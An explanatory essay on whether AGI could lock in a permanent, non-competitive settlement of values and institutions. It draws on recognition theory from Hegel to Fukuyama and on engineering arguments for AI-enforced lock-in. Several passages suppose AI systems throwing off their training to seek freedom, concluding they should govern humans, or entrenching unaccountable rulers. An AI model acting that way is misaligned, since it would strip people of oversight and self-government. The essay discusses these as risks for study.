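# Whether Advanced AI Could Bring About a Stable, Non-Competitive End-State of Values and Institutions

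## What a stable, non-competitive end-state would be

A stable, non-competitive end-state is a hypothetical condition of society in which basic values and institutions have stopped changing, and rivalry between people, states or value systems can no longer change them. People are still born, quarrel, trade and make discoveries, but none of this alters the basic arrangements of who may hold power and how they lose it, who owns what, and which lives the society treats as worth supporting. Religious and political thinkers have long imagined such conditions. The idea has returned in writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, because such AI might work out, run or enforce a settlement in ways no earlier government could.

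Some writers think that AGI could let humanity permanently settle its values and institutions. Others think that human nature or competition would reopen any settlement.

### Three questions in one

The dispute combines three questions: whether values and institutions could stop changing, whether they could do so without competition shaping them, and whether AI would be the cause. These questions can have different answers. If a group whose only aim was expansion outgrew everyone else and took all the available resources, its values might then stay fixed forever, but competition would have selected them. If a world government kept the peace for ten thousand years with ordinary police and record-keeping, that would be a settlement without rivalry in which AI played no part. AI might also work against any settlement, by speeding up contests between states or by producing new ideas faster than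 institutions can absorb them.

The feasibility, likelihood and desirability of a permanent settlement are also separate questions, since one could be feasible but unlikely, or likely and terrible. Cave (2026) addresses desirability in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's in-house institute, arguing that if AGI is to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. With the turmoil of the twentieth century in mind, Cave recommends a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope. That humility is in tension with a permanent settlement, because doubt about one's own values is a reason to leave them open to correction.

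### What "stable" means

A stable equilibrium is a state to which a system returns after small disturbances. A ball resting at the bottom of a valley is in stable equilibrium because it rolls back after a slight push. A ball balanced on a ridge is also in equilibrium, but not a stable one, because a slight push makes it roll away and not return. If h(x) is the height of the ground at position x, the slope h′(x) is zero in both places, but the ground curves upwards at the valley floor (h″(x) > 0) and downwards on the ridge (h″(x) < 0). A hard enough push will still send the ball in the valley over the hill into the next valley. A valley's basin of attraction is the stretch of ground from which a ball rolls back to that valley's floor, and a landscape can have many basins.

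A social arrangement is stable when no one able to change it would gain by doing so. This can be because no one would gain from a change, or because those who would gain can't bring it about. A contented society and a perfectly policed one could therefore be equally stable, and much of the argument over AI depends on which of the two a writer has in mind.

Values and institutions may also hold each other in place. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes them as a joint equilibrium, in which each independently reinforces the other's persistence. On this account, reforms imposed from above often fail because the rules change but people's expectations do not, so the old pattern returns. The paper's evidence is historical, including differences in values that outlived the institutions behind them, but even very long persistence of this kind is far from permanent.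 Because values and institutions are coupled, an AI system that shifted people's values could also unsettle the institutions that depend on those values.

A stable state can still be competitive. Two countries in an arms race may each be worse off disarming alone, so the race continues even though both would prefer a treaty. This is negative-sum competition, rivalry that leaves every party worse off than an available agreement would. A regular cycle is not an end-state either, because the institutions within it do not last, even if the pattern does. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that history looks more like a lava lamp than an equilibrium, with empires growing, becoming unstable and breaking up. He sees the same pattern in nature, where ant colonies grow until traitors appear inside them and bodies devote substantial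 resources to suppressing cancer.

### Four conditions often confused

Ideological argument ends when nobody offers a serious rival to the prevailing idea of legitimate government any longer. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama had this kind of ending in mind when he proposed that liberal democracy might be the last such idea. States could still fight over territory, and people could still bring down a government even if they had no alternative idea of government to offer.

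A fixed constitution keeps a society's rules the same but lets people's values change. This matters for AI-mediated governance, in which AI systems draft, broker, interpret or enforce collective decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that values written into such systems at one date would become entrenched while moral understanding continued to develop. The result would be only half an end-state, because institutions would stay fixed while values kept changing, and the strain between them would grow. How far this would happen depends on design. Engineers could also build a system that follows changes in public opinion, but then the constitution would not be fixed.

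A permanent balance of power requires that the parties' relative strength never change, which is very hard to achieve. Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud's interviewer, pointed out that if any group gains influence even somewhat faster than everyone else, it eventually dominates. If two groups start level and one grows by 1% a year relative to the other, it is about 2.7 times as large after a century and about 21,000 times as large after a millennium. Even a perfect balance would not guarantee settled values, because the parties could radically change their laws and beliefs while staying equally strong. They might also have to compete constantly to stay level.

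Stagnation, finally, is an end to growth, invention and new art. It differs from a stable end-state, since a society can stagnate through constant coups, and an end-state could in principle still be full of discoveries. People who complain that a settled world would be dull are often objecting to stagnation. In practice, though, stability and stagnation are hard to separate, because inventions shift power. Anyone who hopes for fixed institutions alongside continuing discovery has to explain why no discovery would ever disrupt those institutions.

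"Lock-in" is a related term. Here it means an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before, so it can lead to an end-state but is not itself one. A lock-in can also be partial, closing off some futures but leaving many others open. *What is lock-in* collects several definitions, one of which calls a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Another relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. One example would be a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power over a civilisation. A singleton has no outside rivals, but that alone does not protect it from value drift, the unintended change over time in what a person, AI system or institution aims at.

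### Three forces that could reopen a settlement

Recognition means being acknowledged as a person of worth by people whose acknowledgement counts. Wealth cannot supply it directly because it depends on what other people think, which is a problem for any settlement built on abundance. Citizens who feel slighted by the settlement have a motive to overturn it even if they are warm, fed and safe. People who want recognition as superior to others also have a motive if the settlement insists on equality. Whether acknowledgement from an AI system could count is an open question, and a settlement might depend on the answer.

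Competition can change values without anyone wanting it to. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who writes on the long-term future, outlines this worry in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He worries that because power wins competitions and is not the same as goodness, those who trade goodness for power may gain an advantage whenever such a trade is possible. Competition could also survive inside a rich and peaceful society. Duvenaud imagines people who no longer produce anything and live on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The total may grow, but not through their work, so one person's larger share means a smaller share for someone else. People would then have reason to argue that their neighbours' way of life deserves less support than their own, and the government would have to take sides. Duvenaud concedes that this argument is not conclusive, because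 people could also join forces to win a larger payment for all.

Insatiable wants are the remaining difficulty. Satiation is the point at which more resources do little or nothing to satisfy someone's wants further. If most people reached it early, AI-driven abundance would remove much of their reason to compete. But some people might want more without limit, and some wants cannot be satisfied for everyone at once. *When Wanting the Best Is Bad* calls a desire "exclusionary" if satisfying it makes it logically impossible for anyone else to have the same thing. An example is the wish to own the best house in town, rather than just a good one. The best house is a positional good, meaning that its worth depends on having more or better than others, so building more houses cannot satisfy this wish for two households. The paper treats desires as open to rational revision and argues that people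 should reduce exclusionary ones by changing both social structures and their own psychology. If that is right, these desires may not be a permanent obstacle to a settlement.

### Why the question has become practical

In late 2026, AI systems work as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps, and they are improving fast at software engineering and AI research. AGI has not been reached, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes it as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. Control has not kept pace with capability. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), an account of a Berkeley conference of AI researchers, executives, activists and politicians, describes very fast progress in capability and a general sense that there had been no enormous breakthroughs on the biggest challenges, including whether humans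 can keep control of the technology and whom it will serve.

Some of the people building advanced AI, who have some influence over the outcome, now discuss the kind of permanent end-state that was once a subject for philosophy seminars. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who thought superintelligence could only lead to lasting rule by an AI, benevolent if all went well. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco considered this one of the better outcomes. This impression comes from three weeks in the city and is not a measure of opinion in the industry.

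*What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, defends the view that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects depend on much besides its capability. On this view, no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The speaker allows that the framework might fail after a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. If the normal-technology view holds, societies will have longer to adapt, and there is less reason to expect a single moment at which anyone could make their institutions permanent.

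### The post-AGI workshops

A small series of workshops has addressed this question directly. Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised the first, held on 14 July 2025 alongside ICML (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). In their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they asked which positive equilibria are stable, "if any", and whether future civilisations have several basins of attraction. They also asked whether aligning single AIs with single humans would be enough to solve global coordination problems, and whether Malthusian conditions, in which numbers grow until resources barely suffice, make it hard to preserve uncompetitive and idiosyncratic values. The talks ranged from whether good values can compete to whether rivalry between states erodes their citizens' welfare.

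In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud says that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there", and that nobody had proposed an especially plausible course of events in which human interests are respected after AGI. He was less bleak when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, saying that there were no decisive answers but that a field was beginning to form. This is one organiser's opinion of a one-day meeting at which most talks ran for less than ten minutes, and Duvenaud describes himself as an amateur in the social sciences involved. His opinion is good evidence that the subject was undeveloped in 2025, but weak evidence that no good equilibrium exists, because few people had looked for one.

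The premise of the second workshop, on 3 December 2025 in San Diego, was that AI would be transformative and that people could control or align it. The questions covered what should follow, including how to redistribute economic power in a politically stable way and how to keep humans involved in government when machines would be more efficient and do better work. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers' call for applications to the third workshop, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026, included the question closest to the present subject: "Are there equilibria which preserve non-competitive human values?"

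Proposals have since begun to appear, so "no plan" is no longer quite true. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, involves the United States and China agreeing to slow AI development (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). Such an agreement would allow more time, but it would not settle what could remain stable once AGI exists.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

No one can observe a society after AGI, so the evidence is indirect. Philosophical arguments can show that a settlement conflicts with some feature of human desire, if people really have that feature, but they cannot measure how many people have it or how strongly. Engineering arguments can show that machines could preserve a set of instructions for a very long time under stated assumptions, but not that anyone will build them or agree on the instructions. Researchers use formal models to derive what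 follows when, for example, two states compete and the more powerful form of government spreads. The results depend on the models' assumptions, and small changes to those assumptions can reverse the conclusion.

Surveys and economic data record what people want at present levels of wealth, and become less reliable the further one extrapolates. The historical record shows how long institutions have lasted and what ended them, but includes no case involving AGI. Experiments with AI mediators and simulated societies can isolate causes, but only on a small scale and over short periods. The behaviour of present AI systems, and of the companies and states racing to build them, is the most direct evidence of where things are heading, but it dates quickly. Moral argument is about whether a settlement would be good, and bears on whether one will come about only to the extent that it persuades the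 people with the power to make one.

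## Philosophical arguments about recognition

The best-known argument that people fight for recognition as well as for goods comes from G. W. F. Hegel. Alexandre Kojève, in the 1930s, and later Francis Fukuyama developed it into a theory of how history might end. On their account, the demand for recognition drives political change, so change will stop once some set of institutions satisfies that demand. If no institutions can satisfy it, the theory implies that every political order will face pressure to change.

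### Hegel's master and servant

Hegel begins the chapter on lordship and bondage in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807) by claiming that a being exists as self-conscious only through another's acknowledgement. People may be certain of their own worth, but that certainty stays private until someone else confirms it. Hegel thinks one person cannot bring this about alone, so the other must also act.

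When two such beings first meet, neither acknowledges the other. Each looks to the other like an ordinary object, and each wants to show that it is more than a living body. Hegel thinks that only risking one's life can show this, so the two fight. If one dies, the survivor gains nothing, because the dead can't acknowledge anybody. The fight produces a lasting relationship only when one party values survival over victory and submits. The winner then becomes the master, and the loser becomes a servant who works on things for the master to enjoy.

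The master now has someone's acknowledgement, but Hegel calls it "one-sided and unequal", because the master does not acknowledge the servant in return. The master also wanted confirmation from an independent being, but has made the servant dependent. A pianist who forced prisoners to applaud would be in a similar position, because they would clap however badly the pianist played, and the pianist would not respect their judgement anyway.

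The servant does better in the long run. The fear of death has shaken everything that seemed fixed in the servant's life. Work then requires the servant to hold back the desire to consume a thing and instead shape it into something lasting, and the servant can see their own activity in the finished object. The master only consumes, so the master's satisfaction vanishes along with the thing.

Scholars disagree about the purpose of Hegel's chapter. According to Siep (2014), in *Hegel on the Master-Slave Relation*, some recent scholars deny that it concerns social practices or historical processes. If they are right, no political forecast follows from the text alone, and Kojève and Fukuyama have to defend their theories independently. *What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025) questions the reasoning itself, arguing that masters are wrong mainly because they dominate someone, not because they fail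 on their own terms. This matters for the stability of an end-state, because a hierarchy whose masters are perfectly content may last for as long as the servants are unable to overthrow it, whereas one that disappoints even its masters is also weakened by their dissatisfaction.

### Kojève's universal state

Kojève's lectures, collected as *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, treat the struggle between master and servant as the key to all human history. He argues that people, unlike animals, desire other people's desires as well as things. They want others to value them, and they want some objects with no biological use, such as a medal or an enemy's flag, only because others want them.

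Kojève calls the master's position an impasse because only recognition from someone worthy of giving it could satisfy the master, and he sees the servant as an animal or a thing. Masters also cannot develop, because risking one's life is the same act whether the weapon is a stone axe or a machine gun. Workers, however, change themselves as they change their surroundings, and the first axe helps its maker to produce a better one. Servants already recognise their master's worth, so they need only make the master recognise theirs for recognition to become mutual.

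Kojève thinks servants avoided this confrontation for centuries through consoling beliefs. The Stoic held that a slave could be free in thought, the sceptic denied the value of the outside world, and the Christian found equality with the master before God. None of these beliefs changed the servant's actual position. Changing it required a fight, which Kojève locates in the French Revolution and Napoleon's career.

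The outcome is what Kojève calls the universal and homogeneous state, in which class distinctions have disappeared and everyone recognises each citizen's particular worth. Boucher (1998) sums up his condition for true satisfaction as recognition "as an equal by an equal". Once people have that, they have nothing left to fight for, and wars and revolutions cease.

Kojève argues that master and servant must finally be reconciled *if* desire must end in satisfaction. Some desires do, but hunger returns every day, and a desire for applause may grow each time it is met. A state could keep meeting a desire that returned at the same strength, as it can keep feeding people, but not one that grew without limit.

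Kojève also changed his mind about what people would be like after the end of history. At first he wrote that art, love and play would continue, along with everything else that makes people happy. In a note to the second edition, he called this inconsistent. If struggle makes people human, then people without it are animals, who would put up buildings as birds build nests and give concerts as frogs and cicadas do. They might be content, but he would not call them happy. For a time he thought the American way of life already showed this future.

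### Fukuyama's two engines

Fukuyama's *End of History* (1989) described Kojève's universal state as liberal democracy in politics and "easy access to VCRs and stereos" in economics. He thought no later idea of government would improve on this state, though he expected wars to continue, especially among countries that had not yet reached it.

Fukuyama's follow-up book, *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), describes two forces that drive history. One is natural science, which gives history a direction because scientific knowledge accumulates. Any state that fears conquest has to adopt its rivals' technology. Technology also makes new kinds of production possible, and the countries that pursue them come to resemble one another, with central governments, large cities, mass education and, Fukuyama argues, markets. But science does not explain democracy. Meiji Japan, Bismarck's Germany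 and modern Singapore all combined advanced technology with authoritarian rule, and some authoritarian states have grown faster than democracies.

Fukuyama's other engine is *thymos*, Plato's word for the spirited part of the soul. It makes people angry when others treat them as worth less than they are, ashamed when they fall below their own standards, and proud when they receive their due. Fukuyama says that people who had only desires and the ability to calculate would have been content in Franco's Spain, but that real people demand governments that treat them as adults as they grow richer and better educated.

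Fukuyama calls the desire to be recognised as an equal isothymia. In his view, liberal democracy satisfies this desire because citizens acknowledge one another's dignity and the state acknowledges it by granting everyone rights. Aristocracies gave servants no recognition and gave masters only a defective kind, and communism also failed to provide adequate recognition. If no other arrangement could meet the demand better, the pressure that brought down earlier systems should disappear. Fukuyama also argues that democracies that accept each other as legitimate have much less reason to fight wars for prestige.

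Even if recognition works this way, science continues to produce new inventions, which can unsettle even a society whose members are content. Fukuyama later accepted a version of this objection, conceding in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that history could not end while science continued, since biotechnology might alter the human nature on which his argument depended. AGI raises a similar problem, because it could change who holds power without anyone first becoming dissatisfied with their rights.

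Fukuyama also reports an objection from the Left, that capitalism makes people unequal and so they are recognised unequally. Economic growth does not solve this, because some people will always be relatively poor and therefore invisible to their fellow citizens. AI-driven abundance would not solve it either, because rank is a positional good.

### The last man

Fukuyama takes an objection from the Right more seriously. Some people want to be recognized as superior to others, a desire he calls megalothymia, and equal rights cannot satisfy it. Friedrich Nietzsche described a person without this desire as the "last man", who is comfortable but achieves nothing because he no longer wants to be better than anyone. Liberal democracy therefore seems either to frustrate its citizens' ambition or to have removed it.

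Frustrated ambition threatens stability. A world of last men might be contemptible, as Nietzsche thought, but that is a moral objection, and nobody in that world would have a motive to change it. The danger to stability comes from people who fear becoming last men. Fukuyama suggests that they might return to bloody battles for prestige, this time with modern weapons.

Boredom could have the same effect. In an essay for the Illiberalism Studies Program, Joshua Tait, a historian of American conservatism, quotes Fukuyama's prediction that people whose ancestors won the just cause will struggle against it, because they cannot imagine life without struggle. On this view, making a settlement fairer would not protect it, since fairness leaves people with fewer good causes to fight for. Tait is not convinced. He suspects that discontent with liberal democracy is strongest where alternatives are plausible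 and ethnic or religious identities are compelling, not where democracy is most complete. He adds that Western critics of liberalism tend to choose their identities much as other liberals do, and that such commitments often fade. If so, boredom might lead many people to rebel without giving them a rival system to install.

### McCarney's objection and Fukuyama's revisions

In *Shaping Ends*, the philosopher Joseph McCarney argues that Fukuyama's reasoning undermines his own thesis. By the last chapter of his book, Fukuyama concedes that no regime can satisfy everyone everywhere, and that the dissatisfied "will always have the potential to restart history". He compares countries to wagons heading for the same town, but finally admits that the travellers may dislike the town and set off again. McCarney traces this change to Leo Strauss, a critic of Kojève who doubted that equal recognition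 could satisfy very ambitious people.

McCarney finds another problem in Fukuyama's account of the state. A government that grants everyone the same rights does not recognize what makes each person different. People get that recognition from churches, clubs and other communities. But liberal equality conflicts with the exclusiveness of close communities, liberal freedom lets members leave when they like, and markets scatter them. Liberal democracy therefore weakens a source of recognition it depends on. Fukuyama also concedes that democracy has no economic rationale and that authoritarian capitalism may grow faster. McCarney concludes that both of the forces Fukuyama says drive history, economic development and the desire for recognition, lead away from liberal democracy.

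The economic part of this case relied on the success of East Asian economies at the time, and how liberal democracy has fared since 1989 is a historical question. The logical part depends on neither. If unmet demands for recognition drive history, one cannot admit that such demands remain and still claim that history has ended. Fukuyama's best reply would be that a dissatisfied minority may be too weak to matter. But then the settlement would be stable partly because that minority is weak, not only because people are satisfied.

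McCarney draws a different lesson from Hegel. He argues that recognition counts only if people give it freely, which they can do fully only as equals. The quality of recognition therefore falls as inequality rises, and history could end only in a classless society. He acknowledges that this conclusion follows only for someone who already accepts recognition as the starting point. The argument also needs a distinction between standing and achievement. A chess champion values the respect of lower-ranked opponents who are free to withhold it and able to judge the play. People can be equals in the sense McCarney requires and still compete to be the best.

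Fukuyama returned to recognition in *Identity* (2018). According to Tait, the book's theme is that liberal states keep extending recognition to groups that previously lacked it, such as women and sexual minorities, while people who have lost their own traditional ways of gaining recognition resent this as unearned. This complicates the claim that liberal democracy satisfies isothymia, because some citizens may experience their neighbours' gain in status as their own loss even when the government grants equal rights without taking any away.

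### Whether an AI can give recognition

Hegel's and McCarney's arguments suggest that recognition must come from a subject, with a point of view of its own, that is free to withhold it. If recognition from people is scarce, AI systems might be able to supply as much as anyone wants, but by these arguments only if they meet both requirements.

Jensen Suther's essay for the Blog of the APA (2023) gives reasons to doubt that AI meets the first requirement. It draws on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that intelligence requires a body that has learned to deal with tools and obstacles, and a situation in which some things belong and others do not. Without these, a system might produce words of praise even though no one was giving praise. This doubt concerns what kind of thing the system is, so higher scores in mathematics or programming would not answer it, though a robot that learned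 by acting in the world might partly do so. *Ontologies of the Artificial* asks, in Hegel's terms, whether we find ourselves in AI systems and they find themselves in us, but philosophers have no agreed test for this.

An AI that was a subject could still fail the second requirement. If its developers had trained it to be agreeable, its praise would be nearly worthless, like the servant's, because the AI could hardly have done otherwise. Mossakowski and Grass (2026) propose in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* that humans gradually give up control over a developing AGI, much as parents support a child's growing independence. The AGI's acknowledgement would then come to mean something, but the AGI could also refuse to give it, or join the struggle itself by demanding recognition that people were unwilling to grant.

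People might still feel recognised. What citizens feel probably matters more to the stability of a settlement than whether a philosopher would call it recognition, so experiments on whether people feel heard by AI are relevant. But feeling recognised usually involves a belief about the other party. If citizens came to think that nobody was behind the praise, many of them might stop feeling recognised at the same time.

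AI systems could also help people recognise one another without giving recognition themselves. If citizens decided what rights they owed each other and AI systems only administered those rights, recognition would still come from fellow citizens, as it does when a clerk processes an application today. If AI systems decided those rights, people's standing would depend on something other than their fellow citizens. Such a system might have far more information about each person than any official does today, which would answer the complaint that the state is impersonal but would not show that the system's opinion of anyone was worth having.

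### Work that nobody needs

Fukuyama points out that people work for recognition as well as for pay. His examples include the Protestant entrepreneurs of early capitalism and the elites who modernised Japan. With AGI, people would no longer need each other's labour, so this source of recognition would shrink.

In Hegel's terms, humanity would then be in the master's position, consuming what others had made. Kojève's version is harsher, because he thinks the future belongs to whoever does the work, which taken literally would mean the machines. But Hegel thinks the servant gains independence through work only after having feared death, and that without this fear work produces little more than stubbornness. Whether an AI could fear death in this sense is as uncertain as whether it is a subject.

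Hegel's servants come to know themselves by shaping material that resists them, whether or not anyone needs what they make. Someone could get the same benefit from building a boat by hand, even if machines built better ones. The esteem that comes from being needed is harder to replace. Friends and relatives might still need each other for company and care that they would not accept from a machine, but a doctor or an engineer would lose the respect of strangers who used to rely on them.

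Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Does History Have an "End"?* (2024), suggests that AI could also revive sources of recognition that modern economies have weakened. AI tutors might make one-room schools practical again, and instant translation would reduce the need to learn a dominant language. Small communities with strong traditions could flourish, and their members would know one another as individuals, which would address McCarney's complaint about the state. Such communities might also create new rivalries, since they distinguish members from outsiders, and Fukuyama blames the twentieth century's most intense conflicts on demands for national recognition.

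### Contests as an outlet

Liberal societies already direct megalothymia, the desire to be recognized as superior, into contests. Tait recounts that Fukuyama had in mind business, celebrity, sport and elections, and named Donald Trump as an example. Tait objects that success in these fields depends on narrow kinds of merit or on impersonal forces, which leaves no room for heroism.

AI would affect these outlets unevenly. If machines ran companies better than people did, business would offer less scope for human ambition. Sport and games look safer. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for decades, but people still compete for the world championship and follow it.

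Kojève thought he had seen a whole society live this way. After visiting Japan in 1959, he withdrew his prediction that people would turn into animals once history ended. He wrote that Japan had gone almost three centuries without civil or foreign war, and that its nobles had stopped risking their lives but had not taken up work. Instead of living like animals, they had devoted themselves to Noh theatre, the tea ceremony and flower arranging, and competed in refinement. Kojève called this snobbery and expected the West to adopt it.

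The example is encouraging but limited. By Kojève's account, Japan's rulers had isolated the country artificially, and only nobles and the rich practised the highest forms of these arts. He also thought that a snob could commit suicide for the sake of form alone, and mentioned the aeroplane and the torpedo as modern substitutes for the samurai's sword, which suggests that a code of honour can still get people killed after it has lost its political purpose.

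Adding contests can also leave each champion with fewer admirers. In a town of 1,000 people with a single contest, 999 can admire the champion. If the town divides evenly among 100 contests, each champion has nine admirers. People can follow several contests, but their attention is limited, and AI spectators would help only if their admiration counted. The champions may also dispute whose contest matters most.

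The prize in a contest can be real power, as in an election, or only honour, as in a chess tournament. A contest for honour does not change the settlement, but it may not satisfy someone who wants to rule. Real power might, but the winner could use it to change the settlement. Constitutions deal with this by limiting what winners may do, which makes the prize less attractive to the people it is supposed to satisfy. Whether they would accept some other benefit in exchange for rank is a question for bargaining theory.

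Hammond raises the more drastic possibility that technology could let people change their own desires. Drugs such as Ozempic already reduce the desire for food, and a later pill might cure insecurity. Such technology might equally lead to new status competitions over enhanced bodies and minds. A pill that removed megalothymia would produce Nietzsche's last man. The result could be stable if everyone took the pill, but if only some did, those who refused would face less competition for power.

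### Hammond's co-equal subjects

Hammond mainly argues that recognition could also make AI safe. He starts from Hegel's claim that selves depend on one another. Human reason evolved among creatures who learn from each other and hold each other to norms, so a person needs recognition from similar beings to have a sense of self. Trying to escape all social ties is therefore a mistake, because people have authority over their own lives only within a community that grants it. Hammond suggests that an AGI with real reason and autonomy might need a similar upbringing among other agents.

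He contrasts this with Q-learning, a standard method in which a system estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect from taking action a in situation s, and favours actions with high estimates. In that calculation, other people are part of the situation, like walls and doors. If training instead taught an AGI to recognise humans as co-equal subjects, Hammond argues, cooperation with them would be "literally constitutive of the AI's identity". Such an AI would not cooperate as a means to some further goal, so it would not stop when cooperation was no longer useful. Hammond thinks this would overcome instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as power and resources.

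Training can make a system behave as if it recognised people, but this does not show that the system would have a reason to continue once it could examine its own training. Learning a belief through training does not discredit it. Children learn by drill that 7 + 5 is 12 and later see for themselves why it is true. Hammond compares human upbringing with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's judgements to shape an AI's behaviour. The comparison supports his conclusion only if the AI would find on reflection that recognising humans is justified, just as children find that the sum is correct.

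In Hegel's account, people recognise each other because each needs the other's acknowledgement. A much more capable AI might not need ours, since it could get recognition from other AIs. Copies of itself might not count as independent, but rival developers' systems would. Hammond's premises would then show that an AI needs a community, but not that the community has to include humans.

Hammond's own account of intellectual history adds to the doubt. He describes how some of Hegel's followers realised that their values had a history and tried to throw them off, even though they had been raised from birth among people who recognised them. He compares them with an AI that strips away its training. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Hegel and the AI Mind* (2025), Hammond describes a "metaphysical" alignment problem, in which advanced minds will seek freedom for its own sake even if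 their designers specified their values correctly. He cites Kant's view that nobody can impose the moral law on a rational being, who must adopt it for itself. If Kant is right, developers can at most prepare an AI to recognise people, and the AI must come to do so itself. Hammond also accepts some of this risk in the earlier essay, where he expects alignment to remain "a work in progress".

Sincere recognition would not guarantee peace either. Parents can regard their grown children as people of equal worth and still try to run their lives. An AI might respect humans in the same way and conclude that it should govern them.

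### Discontent and the power to act on it

Even a rare motive for reopening a settlement could matter. If one person in 10,000 had an unappeasable wish to rule, a world of eight billion would contain 800,000 such people. Surveys and economic data are needed to estimate how many there really are and what they would accept instead.

People with a motive to overturn a settlement may lack the means. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, so enough resentment among these groups could bring down a government. A ruler whose AI systems did the fighting and administration would depend far less on these groups, and almost everyone might resent the settlement without being able to change it. Hegel's argument offers some hope, because it implies that such a ruler would be dissatisfied too. Kojève accepted that implication but did not expect masters to reform, since he thought a master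 could be killed but never educated.

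## The engineering argument that AI could hold institutions fixed

A government whose soldiers and officials were AI systems could stay in power even if its citizens resented it, but it would still have to survive accidents, outside enemies and the gradual corruption of its aims. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest case that it could in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

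The argument is that AI could feasibly hold an institution fixed, and it includes little discussion of whether anyone would build such an institution. It also assumes a solution to the alignment problem, the still-unsolved problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend. If that problem were solved, an institution would need to preserve an exact specification of its values, keep its AI systems faithful to that specification, and prevent anyone or anything from destroying the whole arrangement.

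### The definition of lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world "very stable" if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. They mean the probability that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations. Such an observer would still treat the weather as random, but would know how civilisations usually turn out.

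A feature of the world is locked in when far fewer long-run outcomes for it remain likely than before. In global value lock-in, that feature is the values of powerful actors. These actors could once have ended up with many different values, but after lock-in they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it.

This definition concerns what will happen rather than what anyone is able to do, so a law is locked in if a ruler could repeal it but is certain never to want to. As the authors admit, a drawback is that it treats a rash decision to freeze society the same as the settled view of people who have thought for centuries and remain open to argument. It also covers some outcomes that are the opposite of a settlement. For example, permanent disunity would be locked in if independent groups sent colonists in different directions, so that nobody could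 ever again coordinate them all.

### Preserving a specification of values

Written constitutions and scriptures record only a little of what their writers thought. Nobody can determine what the Bible's writers would have said about a dilemma raised by modern technology. With AGI, an institution could store a mind that answers such questions. This might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. The values preserved this way could be intricate, such as a requirement that future decisions be democratic, or a ban on certain weapons that does not restrict ordinary life.

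A stored digital mind is a long string of ones and zeros, so the institution can keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose there are five copies and each has an independent probability of 0.01 of becoming corrupt before the next check. The majority is wrong only if at least three are corrupt:

P(failure) = 10(0.01)³(0.99)² + 5(0.01)⁴(0.99) + (0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.00001

A single copy would fail about a thousand times as often. With seven copies, the probability of failure falls to about 0.0000003, so reliability improves much faster than the cost rises.

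In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, a reader named Trammell asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. At that rate, a single unprotected bit would have a 0.4% chance of lasting. With three copies of every bit and a daily majority vote, each bit would almost certainly survive, but a petabyte contains so many bits that about a million would still go wrong. With five copies, the whole petabyte would have a 99.99% chance of surviving.

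Earthquakes and careless deletions destroy many bits at once, so Finnveden added five separate sites. If each site had a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and staff or machines replaced it within a day, the chance that at least one site was always working would be about 99.96%. The full scheme needs 25 petabytes of storage for every petabyte preserved. Trammell wondered whether this overhead would weaken a civilisation against its rivals. Finnveden replied that it would if it applied to all data, but that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would take few resources.

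Computers also make errors while calculating. The remedy is to split a calculation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common answer. With this correction, a calculation of *w* operations takes a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, so going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion only doubles the overhead per operation.

### Shared flaws and yearly risk

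All these figures assume that errors are independent. If the original specification contains a mistake, every copy contains it, and they will all vote for it. Let *c* be the probability of a flaw common to every copy. The total probability of failure with five copies is then

c + (1 − c) × 0.00001

which can never be less than *c*. If *c* is 0.001, five copies bring the total to about 0.00101, and a million copies would not bring it below 0.001. Redundancy therefore works very well against cosmic rays and does nothing about a badly drafted constitution or a model whose training went subtly wrong.

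To last a long time, an institution also needs a very low yearly risk of failure. If it has the same probability *r* of failing each year, its chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − r)ᵀ. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, *r* must be about 1 in 10 million, counting all causes of failure. An institution with a 1% yearly risk has an even chance of failing within 69 years.

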